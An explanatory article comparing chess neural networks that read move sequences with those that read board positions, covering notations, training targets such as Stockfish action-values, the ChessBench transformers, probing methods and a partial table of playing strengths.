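# Chess networks that read moves compared with chess networks that read the board

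## What does each kind of chess network read, and what is it trained to predict?

A chess network is a neural network that takes a description of a chess game as input and outputs a move, an estimate of who will win, or both. Some networks read the list of moves played so far and learn to continue it, much as a chatbot continues a sentence. Others read the position itself, square by square, and learn from the judgements of a chess engine (a program that chooses its moves by calculating many continuations) or from games they play against themselves.

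A *move-reading model* receives only the moves and must infer where the pieces stand. A *board-reading network* receives the current position, as text or as a grid, sometimes with a few earlier positions. The two kinds differ in playing strength and in what researchers have found inside them. They usually also differ in their *training target*, which is what the network learns to output, so any comparison has to separate the effects of input and training target.

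### One position, written two ways

Websites and databases store games in PGN (Portable Game Notation), a plain-text list of moves with an optional header for players, event and result. The moves are usually in SAN (Standard Algebraic Notation), which gives the piece and the square where it lands, so Nf6 is a knight to f6, and d4, with no piece letter, is a pawn to d4. UCI notation, named after the Universal Chess Interface that chess programs use to communicate, gives the starting and landing squares, so these moves become g8f6 and d2d4.

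FEN (Forsyth–Edwards Notation) describes a single position in one line and doesn't record the moves that led to it. The table shows a common opening, 1.d4 Nf6 2.c4 e6, in all three notations.

| Move in SAN | Move in UCI | FEN after the move |
|---|---|---|
| 1.d4 | d2d4 | `rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/3P4/8/PPP1PPPP/RNBQKBNR b KQkq d3 0 1` |
| 1...Nf6 | g8f6 | `rnbqkb1r/pppppppp/5n2/8/3P4/8/PPP1PPPP/RNBQKBNR w KQkq - 1 2` |
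| 2.c4 | c2c4 | `rnbqkb1r/pppppppp/5n2/8/2PP4/8/PP2PPPP/RNBQKBNR b KQkq c3 0 2` |
| 2...e6 | e7e6 | `rnbqkb1r/pppp1ppp/4pn2/8/2PP4/8/PP2PPPP/RNBQKBNR w KQkq - 0 3` |

A FEN string has six fields. The first describes the board from the eighth rank down to the first, using capitals for White's pieces, lower case for Black's, and digits for runs of empty squares. For example, `4pn2` means four empty squares, a black pawn, a black knight and two empty squares. The other five fields give the side to move, the castling rights still available, the square on which an en passant capture could land (a dash if there is none), the number of half-moves since the last capture or pawn move, and the current full-move number.

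If White pushes the c-pawn first (1.c4 Nf6 2.d4 e6), the FEN after White's second move differs from the one in the table only in the en passant field, which is d3 instead of c3. Black's reply clears that field, and the two games reach the same string. If Black also swaps the order (1.d4 e6 2.c4 Nf6), the pieces stand on the same squares, but the half-move counter is 1 instead of 0 because the last move was a knight's. FEN therefore keeps a little of the game's history.

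Junkin and Nathanson (2025), in *Causal Masking on Spatial Data*, describe the relation between the two formats as a function G from the set of legal move sequences to the set of FEN strings. G is easy to compute by setting up the initial position, playing each move in turn, removing any captured piece, and updating the other five fields. It is also many-to-one, because many different sequences can lead to the same position. For example, you can't tell from the final string above which white pawn moved first.

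In real games, different move orders often lead to the same position. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), which introduced DeepMind's AlphaZero, includes ten sample games. Three of them follow three different move orders to the same position, which they reach when Black castles on move six.

Suppose h is a good rule for choosing a move in a position. A board-reading network has to learn h, while a move-reading model has to learn something equivalent to h(G(p)) for a move sequence p. This means rebuilding the board, or at least the parts that matter, before choosing a move. Junkin and Nathanson suspect, without offering a proof, that this extra step makes the task harder for a network of a given size. A model could sometimes skip the step, for example by continuing a well-known opening from memory without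 tracking any pieces.

### What the board loses and what the moves hide

A position on its own omits the positions that came before it, which matter because a game can end in a draw if the same position occurs three times. For example, after 1.Nf3 Nf6 2.Ng1 Ng8 the pieces are back where they started, and repeating those moves produces the starting position a third time. The half-move counter in the FEN rises to 4 and then to 8, but no field records whether the position has occurred before. The networks in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) read a single FEN, so added code checks whether the intended move would complete a threefold repetition and, if so, resets that move's estimated winning chance to 50%. The networks still cannot detect such a draw several moves ahead.

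The order of earlier moves helps predict what a person will play, even when it makes no difference under the rules, because players follow plans and an odd move may reveal how strong they are. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by giving a board-reading network different numbers of earlier positions. The network predicted human moves substantially better with seven earlier positions than with none, but showed no significant gain between seven and thirty-one.

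A move list loses nothing that G could recover, so it contains at least as much information as the FEN, but it doesn't show directly where the pieces are. One of the AlphaZero games begins 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5 Nf6 4.d3 Bc5 5.Bxc6. The x in the last move marks a capture but not which piece was captured, so a reader has to remember Black's second move to know that it was a knight. In UCI the same move is b5c6, which shows neither the capture nor that a bishop moved. White's kingside castling is e1g1, which gives only the king's squares even though the rook also moves. Forty moves into a game, a rook may still be on a1, where it started, without ever having appeared in the text.

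Move-reading models differ in how they split the text of a game into symbols. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) fed his networks PGN one character at a time, from a vocabulary of 32 characters, so Nf6 arrives as three symbols. Allie, a Carnegie Mellon system built to play like people (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024, *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*), has one symbol for each of the 1,968 possible UCI moves. It also receives both players' ratings and the time limit, so it doesn't read only moves, but these extras reveal nothing about the board. The sequence format is also practical, because one pass over a game of eighty moves gives the network eighty predictions to learn from, whereas a board-reading network has to process each position separately.

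### The board as a stack of grids

Some board-reading networks take the position as text, and others take it as a grid. The transformers of Ruoss and colleagues, called the ChessBench models here after their training dataset, take the FEN as text. Ruoss and colleagues first expand the digits that count empty squares into dots, so `r1bqk2r` becomes `r.bqk..r`. Every position then has the same length of 77 symbols, with 64 for the squares and 13 for everything else.

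AlphaZero and its open-source successor Leela Chess Zero (Leela) take a stack of *planes*, which are 8×8 grids of numbers that each encode one fact about the board. *Representation Matters for Mastering Chess* (2023) explains that some planes hold only zeros and ones, such as one with a 1 wherever the side to move has a pawn, while others hold a count, with the same scaled number on all 64 squares. AlphaZero uses 14 planes per position: six for the mover's piece types, six for the opponent's, and two for the number of repetitions. It stacks the current position and the seven before it, then adds seven planes for the colour to move, the number of moves played, the four castling rights and the number of moves without progress. The total is 8 × 14 + 7 = 119 planes. They always show the board from the perspective of the player to move.

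McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, describe the strength gained from the seven earlier positions as marginal and say that one position already captures the full state. This is almost right, but their list of input planes has none for en passant, so without the previous position a network could not tell whether a pawn has just moved two squares.

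Leela's input is almost the same. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) lists 112 planes, 13 for each of eight positions and the rest for castling rights, the side to move, the fifty-move clock and the like. Recent versions of Leela are *square-token networks*, transformers that process 64 input tokens, one per square. They receive the same information as 64 lists of 112 numbers instead of 112 grids of 64 numbers, and each token corresponds to the same square through all the layers.

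A network that reads only the last eight positions still loses information about earlier moves. The three AlphaZero games with different move orders continue identically up to White's eleventh move, e4. By then the eight positions go back only to the one after Black's seventh move, so a network with AlphaZero's input would receive exactly the same numbers in all three games, while a move-reading model would receive three different texts. The main table in Ruoss and colleagues lists the input of AlphaZero and Leela as "PGN", but the label there means access to the game's history. Both networks read planes rather than a list of moves.

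### What the networks learn to output

Karvonen trained his networks to predict the next character in the records of 16 million human games from Lichess, a free chess website. The training rewarded them only for giving a high probability to the character that came next, whether it was part of a brilliant move, a blunder, or a move number. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a general-purpose language model, was first trained in a similar way on a vast body of text, some of it presumably chess, and then trained to follow instructions. Zhang and colleagues, who prompted it with PGN, know of no explicit chess training that it received.

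Maia and Allie are trained to predict a human's whole move. A team led by Reid McIlroy-Young published Maia in 2020 as a family of nine convolutional networks, each trained on Lichess players in one rating range. Allie also predicts how many seconds the player spent on the move and the final result of the game, both of which are recorded in the database. Maia-3, a 2026 network by Monroe and colleagues, is trained to predict the move and the result.

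Predicting the next character is similar to predicting a human's move, since a model that writes the likeliest next characters spells out a likely human move. But a character-level model can also write an illegal move or a string that isn't a move. AlphaZero avoids illegal moves by setting their probability to zero before it chooses.

Imitation also limits a network's strength to some degree, though how firmly is debatable. Junkin and Nathanson hold that a network that learns to copy a player cannot exceed that player. Zhang and colleagues cite a contrary result from another team, in which a transformer trained on human games played above the level of those games. It did so when sampled at low temperature, which made it stick closely to its most probable moves. A plausible reason is that players blunder in different ways, while many of them choose the same good moves.

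An engine can supply the move in place of a human. For ChessBench the teacher was Stockfish 16, a very strong engine that combines deep search with a small, fast neural network. Copying the top choice of a chosen player or engine goes by the name *behavioural cloning*. An engine can also supply numbers. The *state-value* of a position is the estimated chance of winning from it, between 0% and 100%. The *action-value* Q(s, a) is the estimated chance after playing move a in position s. The best move follows directly, as the legal move with the highest action-value:

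a*(s) = argmaxₐ Q(s, a)

A network trained on cloned moves learns only which move ranked first, while one trained on action-values also learns whether the second-best move was nearly as good or lost a queen. Ruoss and colleagues trained networks on all three targets and used action-values for their main models. Training on an engine's moves or evaluations is called *engine distillation*.

AlphaZero had no teacher at the outset. Its network f takes a position s and outputs a vector p of move probabilities and a number v, the expected result between −1 and +1. The network starts with random weights and plays games against itself, choosing each move with *Monte Carlo tree search*. The search runs 800 simulations per move. Each simulation walks down the tree of possible continuations, preferring moves that the network thinks probable, that have led to good values, and that the search has tried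 less often so far. The proportions in which the search visited the moves at the root form a new probability vector π, generally a better guide than p because it includes some looking ahead. When the game ends, its result z is −1, 0 or +1. Training then adjusts the weights θ to reduce

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the value towards the actual result. The second pulls the move probabilities the network gives without search towards those the search gives after 800 simulations, and the last keeps the weights small. The improved network makes the search stronger, and it plays the next games used for training. Silver and colleagues ran this loop for 44 million chess games.

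Leela began as a public recreation of this method, but Monroe and colleagues trained new networks on an earlier Leela network's self-play instead of generating games during training. They used a fixed set of games from a run of April 2024, in which the earlier network searched 600 positions per move, and trained on the stored search results and game outcomes. This stage is distillation, and it differs from ChessBench mainly in its teacher and labels. The teacher is Leela's own search rather than Stockfish's, and the labels are a distribution over moves and a game result rather than a winning percentage for every move.

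### Ratings, accuracy scores and ways of looking inside

The *Elo rating* measures strength from results. If a player rated R meets an opponent rated R′, the expected score E (a win counts 1, a draw ½) is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R′ − R)/400))

A 100-point rating lead gives an expected score of about 64%, and a 400-point lead gives about 91%. After N games with total score W, a player's rating changes by K(W − N·E), where E is the expected score per game and K is a constant (Junkin and Nathanson use 16). Expected scores depend only on rating differences, so adding 500 points to everyone in a group changes no predictions. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and each tournament has to set it by giving some participant a known rating.

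Ratings earned against different pools of opponents can't be compared directly. The largest ChessBench model, for example, earned a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess and 2299 against bots on the same site. The network was the same, so the 596-point gap comes from differences between the opponents, including humans' tendency to resign lost games, which bots don't share, and perhaps bots' ability to punish errors harder.

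Accuracy scores also need caution because they can measure different things. *Best-move accuracy* is how often a network picks the engine's top move, and *move-matching accuracy* is how often it picks the move the human played. A perfect copy of a weak player would have high move-matching accuracy but low best-move accuracy. Strength comparisons between networks often concern *searchless play*, in which the program chooses a move from the network's outputs without exploring a tree of continuations.

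To find out what a network represents internally, researchers often train a *linear probe*. They record the network's activations (the numbers that its intermediate layers produce) for many positions and fit a simple linear formula that predicts some quantity from them, such as whether a square holds a white knight:

g(z) = w·z + b

Here z is the list of activations, and w and b are what the probe learns. For yes/no questions, a squashing function turns the output into a probability. Because the formula is simple, the probe's success suggests that the layer already holds the quantity in an accessible form. As controls, McGrath and colleagues fit the same probe to the raw input, to see what the network's computation contributed, and to random targets, to see how much a probe can fit through flexibility alone.

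The raw-input control shows why the same probing result means different things for the two kinds of network. If a probe finds the piece positions inside a move-reading model, the model must have computed them, because the board is not a linear function of the characters in a PGN string. A board-reading network receives the piece positions in its input planes, so recovering them with a probe proves almost nothing. The interesting probes of these networks look for properties that no input plane encodes explicitly, such as king safety.

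A probe shows that information correlates with a network's activations, but the network might never use that information. *Activation patching* tests whether it does. The researcher runs the network on one position and on a slightly altered one, copies some of the activations from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. A large change means that the output depended on those activations. The altered position must make sense, which is hard to arrange for a network that also reads seven earlier boards, because moving a piece on the current board would contradict the earlier ones. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) therefore uses a version of Leela fine-tuned to read only the current board, reportedly with no loss in performance.

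### The systems side by side

| System | What it reads | What it learns to output | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen's model (2024) | PGN, character by character | Next character | Human games |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | PGN inside a text prompt | Next piece of text | General text, then instruction tuning |
| Allie (2024) | UCI moves, both ratings, time limit | Human's move, thinking time, result | Human games |
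| Maia (2020) | The board, without the full move history | Human's move | Human games, by rating range |
| Maia-3 (2026) | Current and seven earlier positions, both ratings | Human's move, result | Human games |
| ChessBench models (2024) | One FEN and a candidate move | Action-value | Stockfish 16 |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Planes for eight positions | Search's move distribution, result | Its own games |
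| Leela Chess Zero | Planes for eight positions | Search's move distribution, result | Self-play games, recently stored ones |

In the table, all three rows for move-reading networks have labels from human games and human text. Every row with labels from an engine or a tree search is for a network that reads the board. So if the ChessBench models outplay Karvonen's, we can't tell from the table alone whether the reason is the FEN input or the Stockfish labels.

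The networks in the human-move rows come closest to having the same target with different inputs, but they also differ in size and design. Allie is a transformer with 355 million parameters, whose training started from the weights of the language model GPT-2. Maia is nine much smaller convolutional networks, and Maia-3 has 79 million parameters and an architecture designed for the chessboard. Junkin and Nathanson trained the same small architecture on both formats, but they changed the training data along with the input. Their move-reading model learned from whole games between full-strength Stockfish and a range of weaker engines, while their board-reading model learned from ChessBench positions, each labelled with Stockfish's best move.

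## How does a transformer learn to play from Stockfish's evaluations?

In 2024, Ruoss and colleagues isolated the effect of the training target, which Junkin and Nathanson's comparison can't do. They trained the same small transformer on three different targets from Stockfish 16, using a FEN string as the input each time. They then had the three networks play each other without search.

*Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (February 2024) is named after the Lichess rating that its largest network earned against humans. The October 2024 revision, *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, changed the loss function and added a test of legal moves.

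### From ten million games to fifteen billion labels

Ruoss and colleagues started with 10 million Lichess games from February 2023, played mostly by people of widely varying strength. They extracted every position and removed duplicates, which left about 530 million. They then ran Stockfish for 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position and recorded its estimate of the winning chances after that move. A position has about 29 legal moves on average, so this produced 15.32 billion of these estimates, called action-values. Computing them on a single processor would have taken roughly 8,680 days.

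The dataset also has two smaller sets of labels. One gives each position's state-value, taken from a single 50-millisecond Stockfish run. The other gives the best move, meaning the one with the highest action-value, for behavioural cloning. None of the labels depends on the move the human played. The games only provide varied positions, including the messy ones that follow a blunder.

Stockfish reports its evaluations in *centipawns*, or hundredths of a pawn. To turn them into winning chances, Ruoss and colleagues used the conversion formula that Lichess publishes:

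win% = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

For a one-pawn advantage (+100), the exponential is exp(−0.368) ≈ 0.692, and 100/1.692 gives 59.1%. Ruoss and colleagues then divided the range from 0% to 100% into 128 equal bins, each 0.78 percentage points wide. Since 59.1/0.78125 is about 75.7, the value falls in the 76th bin. The same calculation gives these results for other evaluations:

| Stockfish's evaluation | Win% | Bin (of 128) |
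|---|---|---|
| −100 | 40.9 | 53rd |
| +100 | 59.1 | 76th |
| +300 | 75.1 | 97th |
| +900 | 96.5 | 124th |
| +1400 | 99.4 | 128th |
| Forced mate in any number of moves | 100 | 128th |

The curve is steepest when the position is balanced. Near equality one bin covers about 8 centipawns, so the labels distinguish fairly small advantages. Around +900 one bin covers more than 60 centipawns, and everything above roughly +1316 shares the last bin with every forced checkmate. This suits a player that needs to find good moves in close games, but once a game is won, a move that forces checkmate can get the same label as one that only keeps a large advantage.

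The labels also contain noise. Fifty milliseconds is a short time for a chess engine. Stockfish also kept its cache of earlier calculations as it worked through the moves in a position, so its evaluations of the first moves were less reliable than those of later ones.

For testing, Ruoss and colleagues labelled 1,000 games from the following month in the same way, which gave about 60,000 positions. Of these, 14.7% also occur in the largest training set, because the number of early positions is limited and players like popular openings. In a separate set of 10,000 Lichess puzzles, only 1.33% of the starting positions occur in the training data. A network must also play a puzzle's whole solution correctly to solve it, so memory of the training positions can't explain much of its puzzle score.

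### The position as 77 symbols

The networks receive a FEN string with one token per character. Ruoss and colleagues expand the digits for empty squares and pad the other fields to a fixed length, so that each place in the string always has the same meaning. In the position after 1.d4 Nf6 2.c4 e6, the missing en passant square becomes `-.` and the move number 3 becomes `3..`. The appendix lists 64 characters for the board, one for the side to move, four for castling, two for en passant, two for the half-move clock and three for the move number. These add up to 76, one short of the 77 given in the main text.

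A `b` among the first 64 characters means a black bishop, but a `b` in the side-to-move field means that Black is to move. A learned *positional encoding*, which adds a different set of numbers at each place in the sequence, lets the network distinguish the two. The board keeps the same orientation when Black is to move, unlike in AlphaZero's input, so a ChessBench model has to learn a pattern for White and its mirror image for Black.

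The network reads a candidate move as one more token, out of the 1,968 possible UCI moves. A queen has 1,456 possible moves across all the squares of an empty board, and these cover the moves of every piece except the knight. Knights add 336 moves, and pawn promotions add 176 because UCI appends a letter for the new piece. Ruoss and colleagues sorted the moves alphanumerically and used each move's number in the list as its token.

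The ChessBench models follow the design of a language model but omit the *causal mask*, which prevents each token from drawing on any later token. Language models normally have this mask because they would otherwise learn to copy the next word instead of predicting it, but it has no purpose on a chessboard. The expanded FEN starts with the eighth rank, so with a mask the token for a8 could draw on no other square, while the token for h1 could draw on all of them. Without the mask, every square's token can use information from every other square.

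Without the mask, the FEN text looks rather like the input of a square-token network, since 64 of its symbols correspond to the 64 squares. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes one such network, Leela's BT4, which has 64 tokens and 15 layers. The main difference is that a ChessBench token initially identifies one character, while a Leela token also includes what stood on its square in earlier positions.

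Ruoss and colleagues deliberately kept their design generic to test whether a standard transformer could approximate a search engine. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) contrasts this design with its own networks, which were optimised for playing strength. The ChessBench results therefore don't show how strong a board-reading network of a given size can be.

### Predicting a number by choosing a bin

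The simplest way to train a network on action-values would be *regression*, in which the network outputs one number and training reduces the squared error. Ruoss and colleagues treated the problem as classification instead. The network outputs a probability for each of the 128 bins, and its estimate is the average of the bin values zᵢ, weighted by those probabilities:

Q̂(s, a) = Σᵢ zᵢ P(zᵢ | s, a)

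In the February version, each label put all the weight on the correct bin (a *one-hot* label). The loss was −log P(zᵢ | s, a), where zᵢ is the bin that contains Stockfish's value. This loss ignores the order of the bins. If the 76th bin is correct and the network gives it a probability of 1%, the loss is the same whether the rest of the probability is on the 77th bin or the 3rd. One-hot labels also lose any difference between values in the same bin.

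The October version uses *HL-Gauss*, a loss that treats neighbouring bins as nearly right. It centres a bell curve on Stockfish's value q and gives each bin the share of the curve that lies over it:

pᵢ = Φ((uᵢ − q)/σ) − Φ((lᵢ − q)/σ)

Here lᵢ and uᵢ are the lower and upper edges of the bin, σ is the width of the bell curve, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The loss compares these target shares with the network's probabilities:

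loss = −Σᵢ pᵢ log P(zᵢ | s, a)

The curve's standard deviation, σ, is three quarters of a bin's width, or about 0.59 percentage points with 128 bins. For the one-pawn advantage above, with q = 59.1%, the 76th bin gets 49% of the weight, the 77th gets 28%, the 75th gets 18%, and almost all of the remaining 5% goes to the 74th and 78th. The 77th gets more than the 75th because 59.1% lies in the upper part of its bin, so the label retains some information about where in the bin the value fell.

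The change followed a direct test on the same chess data. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) trained networks of 9, 137 and 270 million parameters with each kind of label and tested them on 10,000 puzzles. HL-Gauss did better than one-hot labels, and the largest network nearly matched an AlphaZero that searched 400 positions per move. The paper describes the gain in chess as 70%, but this figure refers to the gap between the network and Stockfish. Puzzle accuracy could not have risen nearly that much, because the largest network with one-hot labels already solved 93.5% of the puzzles.

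Farebrother and colleagues left regression out of their chess test, saying that Ruoss and colleagues had already shown it to be worse than one-hot labels. The evidence for this is mixed. In the February experiments with 9-million-parameter networks, classification picked Stockfish's top move more often (62.3% against 58.9%) and ranked the moves better, but regression solved slightly more puzzles (82.6% against 81.3%). Farebrother and colleagues measured puzzle accuracy.

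Their experiments on Atari games suggest why HL-Gauss might help. When they added random noise to the rewards, networks trained with HL-Gauss lost less performance than networks trained with regression. When they made the games deterministic, the two did about equally well. Chess is deterministic, but 50-millisecond evaluations are imprecise, so HL-Gauss may help there too. They also found that the best width for the bell curve didn't depend on the number of bins, which suggests that HL-Gauss uses the order of the values as well as preventing overfitting.

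The number of bins makes little difference. In the February version, networks with 16 bins solved 83.0% of puzzles, those with 64 solved 84.4%, the highest share, and those with 256 solved 83.7%. With 16 bins, each covers more than six percentage points of win probability, but the network's estimate is a weighted average across the bins, so it can still rank two moves whose labels fall in the same bin.

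### Three targets and how each one chooses a move

All three kinds of network read the position s as 77 tokens. They differ in what else they read, what they output and how their outputs become moves.

The **action-value** network reads the position and one legal move, and predicts Stockfish's value for that move. To choose a move, a program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the highest estimate:

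a_AV(s) = argmaxₐ Q̂(s, a)

The **state-value** network reads only a position and predicts Stockfish's value V(s) for the player to move. To choose a move, a program plays each legal move on a copy of the board, which gives a new position T(s, a), and runs the network on it. It is then the opponent's turn, so the program picks the move that leaves the opponent with the lowest estimate:

a_SV(s) = argminₐ V̂(T(s, a))

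The **behavioural cloning** network reads a position and outputs a probability for each of the 1,968 moves. Its loss is −log P(a* | s), where a* is Stockfish's best move, and the program picks the move with the highest probability:

a_BC(s) = argmaxₐ P(a | s)

In a position with 30 legal moves, the two value networks need 30 passes to choose one, while cloning needs one. For the state-value network, ordinary code works out the board after each move, whereas the action-value network has to work out the effect of a move itself. Ruoss and colleagues accept that the state-value method could be called a one-step search, so they claim to play "without search" only for the action-value and cloning networks.

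For the first five moves of a game, the programs sample from the network's estimates with a little randomness instead of always taking the top choice, so that an opponent can't win repeatedly with one prepared line.

### What the choice of target changes

To compare the targets, Ruoss and colleagues trained 9-million-parameter networks on data from 1 million games. They measured how often each network picked Stockfish's top move and how often it solved puzzles. They also used *Kendall's τ*, which compares the network's ranking of all the legal moves with Stockfish's and runs from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (the same order). They had each pair of networks play 200 games and calculated Elo ratings from the results, with the cloning network's rating set to 0.

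| Target | Stockfish's top move | Puzzles solved | Kendall's τ | Elo, same number of games | Elo, same number of data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-value | 63.0% | 83.3% | 0.259 | +492 (±31) | +252 (±22) |
| State-value | 58.5% | 77.5% | 0.215 | +257 (±23) | +264 (±22) |
| Behavioural cloning | 56.7% | 65.7% | 0.116 | 0 (±28) | 0 (±24) |

When all three networks learn from the same games, the action-value network is by far the strongest. Its 235-point lead over the state-value network corresponds to an expected score of about 79%. But the action-value network also had roughly 29 times as many labels to learn from, because a million games provide about 1.6 billion action-values and about 55 million positions, each with one state-value and one best move.

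The last column corrects for this by showing the results when every network is trained on 40 million data points. The 12-point difference that remains between the action-value and state-value networks is within the margin of error. The state-value network is slightly ahead on puzzles and top moves, and the action-value network still leads only in ranking the moves, the skill closest to its training.

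Each column has its own zero, so the fall from +492 to +252 doesn't directly measure how much weaker the action-value network became. But the state-value network stayed about the same distance from the cloning network, and the labels for both fell only from 55 million to 40 million. Most of the change therefore probably comes from cutting the action-values from 1.6 billion to 40 million.

Much of the benefit of action-values therefore comes from getting more labels out of each game. Each label needs its own 50-millisecond run of Stockfish, so labelling all 530 million positions would take about 8,680 days of engine time with action-values, compared with about 307 days with state-values. In the same 8,680 days, Ruoss and colleagues could have computed state-values for the positions from roughly 290 million games. It is unclear whether that would have worked as well, because the equal-data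 comparison covers only a small network and 40 million labels.

Even with equal data, the cloning model is about 250 Elo points weaker than the models trained on value targets, so it would score only about 19% against either of them. Its labels also take the most engine time to make, since Stockfish has to evaluate every legal move to find the best one.

Ruoss and colleagues suspect that cloning lags because its labels record only which move Stockfish ranked first. The other scores fit this explanation. The cloning and state-value networks differ by only 1.8 percentage points in how often they pick Stockfish's top move, but by 11.8 points on puzzles and by a wide margin in games. A plausible reason is that a value network that misses the best move tends to pick one nearly as good, while a cloning network has learned little about which of the other moves are safe.

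They also think cloning could nearly catch up if it learned from Stockfish's full distribution over moves instead of only the top move, but they didn't test this. Leela's networks learn from something similar, the share of its search that goes to each move. One of these networks, BT4, plays at grandmaster level from its move probabilities alone, according to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. This fits the idea that predicting moves can work well with richer labels, but it isn't a controlled test because BT4 differs from the cloning network in size, input and teacher. Some recent work still trains networks to predict moves directly with Stockfish as the teacher. The searchless transformer in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) learned from Stockfish 17 and outputs the next move for any position.

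Changing only the training target changed a small board-reading network's rating by about 250 points with equal data, and by almost 500 with equal games. An unadjusted comparison between a ChessBench model and a move-reading network that imitates moves could therefore show a large gap even if reading moves and reading the board worked equally well. The effect may differ in size for larger networks, or for networks that imitate humans, whose moves vary more than Stockfish's.

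### Why the strongest network picks illegal moves

In normal play, the network chooses only among legal moves. In the October version, Ruoss and colleagues also removed this filter and let the networks choose from all 1,968 moves. On test positions, the cloning network picked a legal move 99.5% of the time. The action-value network did so 0.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. A random choice would be legal about 1.5% of the time, since an average position has about 29 legal moves.

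Stockfish evaluated only legal moves, so training gave the action-value network no information about the value of illegal ones. In each position, the network gives arbitrary values to about 1,940 illegal moves, and the highest of these is usually above its value for the best legal move. Some illegal moves might get high values because they would be very good if the rules allowed them, such as a rook jumping over its own pawn to capture a queen, but nobody has tested this explanation.

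The cloning network learns to avoid illegal moves even though no one labels them. Its 1,968 probabilities must add up to 1, so raising the probability of Stockfish's move in training lowers the others, and Stockfish's move is never illegal. It also picks legal moves almost every time on puzzles, whose positions are unlike most of the training set. The same architecture can therefore learn which moves are legal when its training target requires it.

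The action-value network's 0.5% is weak evidence of whether it has learned how the pieces move. To estimate the value of a legal capture accurately, it has to account for which piece disappears and what the opponent can do next, but its training never required it to separate legal moves from illegal ones. The same caution applies to legality scores for move-reading models, because a network trained to continue real games also never sees an illegal move as the right answer.

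### Depth, data and the quality of the teacher

Search is a step-by-step process, so Ruoss and colleagues wondered whether deeper networks would play better. If each layer could carry out one step, a network with more layers could follow a longer calculation. They varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters fixed, so the shallower networks had wider layers. In the February version, the network with two layers solved 62.3% of puzzles, four layers 76.2%, eight layers 81.3% and sixteen layers 80.4%.

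Adding layers clearly helps up to about eight. This is consistent with the network needing several steps to evaluate a position, but it doesn't show that those steps resemble a search, since recognising threats and combining them would also take several layers. It is hard to tell why the gains level off after eight, because a sixteen-layer network with the same number of parameters has narrower layers, which may cancel out the benefit of depth. The 270-million-parameter model has sixteen layers and uses 1,024 numbers per token in each, four times as many as the 9-million-parameter model.

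The amount of training data also mattered. Ruoss and colleagues trained networks with 400,000 to 34 million parameters on positions from 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million games. With 10,000 games, networks with 7 million parameters or more began to overfit, improving on the training data while getting worse on new positions. With 100,000 games or more, the overfitting disappeared and larger networks were generally better.

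Giving Stockfish more time per move made little difference for a 9-million-parameter network trained on 1 million games. Raising the time from 0.05 to 0.1 seconds increased puzzle accuracy from 84.0% to 85.4%, but 0.5 seconds gave only 83.3%. Label precision doesn't seem to be the main limit at this scale.

The choice of positions had the largest effect of these changes. Opening positions recur often in real games, but once duplicates are removed, they appear no more often in the data than any other position. When Ruoss and colleagues instead sampled positions as often as they occur in games, puzzle accuracy fell from 83.3% to 49.9%, and the share of positions where the network chose the top move fell from 63.0% to 48.2%. They attribute the drop to the loss of variety.

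This matters for comparisons with move-reading models because a network that learns from whole games can't easily avoid repeated positions. Every game starts from the same position, and many follow the same popular lines. A ChessBench model can train on a single copy of each position, so its advantage over a move-reading model may partly come from the data its input format allows. The size of the drop may be different for move-reading models, though, because the sampling experiment used board-reading networks with Stockfish labels.

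### Repetition and won positions

A network that reads a single FEN has no memory of the game. This caused two problems when the ChessBench models played people and bots, one of which was threefold repetition. The code added around the network detects repetition only one move ahead.

The other problem is that the models can fail to make progress in won positions. In one game, the 9-million-parameter model had a checkmate in three moves, starting with a knight check on h6. It played a different knight check instead, which led to checkmate in five. Both moves had a label of 100%, so the training did not teach the network to prefer the faster one. It might then switch from one winning plan to another on each turn. Each extra move is another chance of a mistake, so a won game can end in a draw or even a loss.

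The workaround uses Stockfish when the network's top five moves all have estimates above 99%. If Stockfish confirms that they are winning, the program plays whichever of the five Stockfish prefers. This can prevent the network from throwing away a win, but it can't turn a bad position into a good one, because it applies only when the network already has several winning moves. In those positions, the complete system isn't strictly searchless.

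Repetition and dithering have different causes, though Ruoss and colleagues trace both to the missing move history. Repetition depends on earlier positions, so no change to the labels could fix it completely. Dithering comes largely from the labels. If they gave a higher value to a checkmate in three than to a checkmate in five, a network with no memory could choose the faster one on every turn and make steady progress. Adding the move history might help the network stick to a plan, but the labels still wouldn't favor the shorter one.

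The forum post *Skepticism About DeepMind’s “Grandmaster-Level” Chess Without Search* criticized the workarounds as quirks of a system that Ruoss and colleagues presented as searchless. The post's author later added that the researchers had replied with results showing that the bot was as strong as they had claimed, but those results are unpublished, so readers can't check them.

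## How strong is each kind of network without search?

In October 2024, Ruoss and colleagues entered eleven chess programs in one tournament: their three ChessBench models, Stockfish at two settings, and the networks of AlphaZero and Leela with and without search. They tested GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, the one model in the comparison that reads moves, only on 10,000 puzzles and in games on Lichess.

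| Program | Input | Search | Tournament Elo | Lichess Elo against bots | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChessBench 9M | FEN | No | 2025 | 2054 | 88.9% |
| ChessBench 136M | FEN | No | 2259 | 2156 | 94.5% |
| ChessBench 270M | FEN | No | 2299 | 2299 | 95.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | PGN | No | – | 1755 | 66.5% |
| AlphaZero, policy network | Planes | No | 1777 | – | 56.1% |
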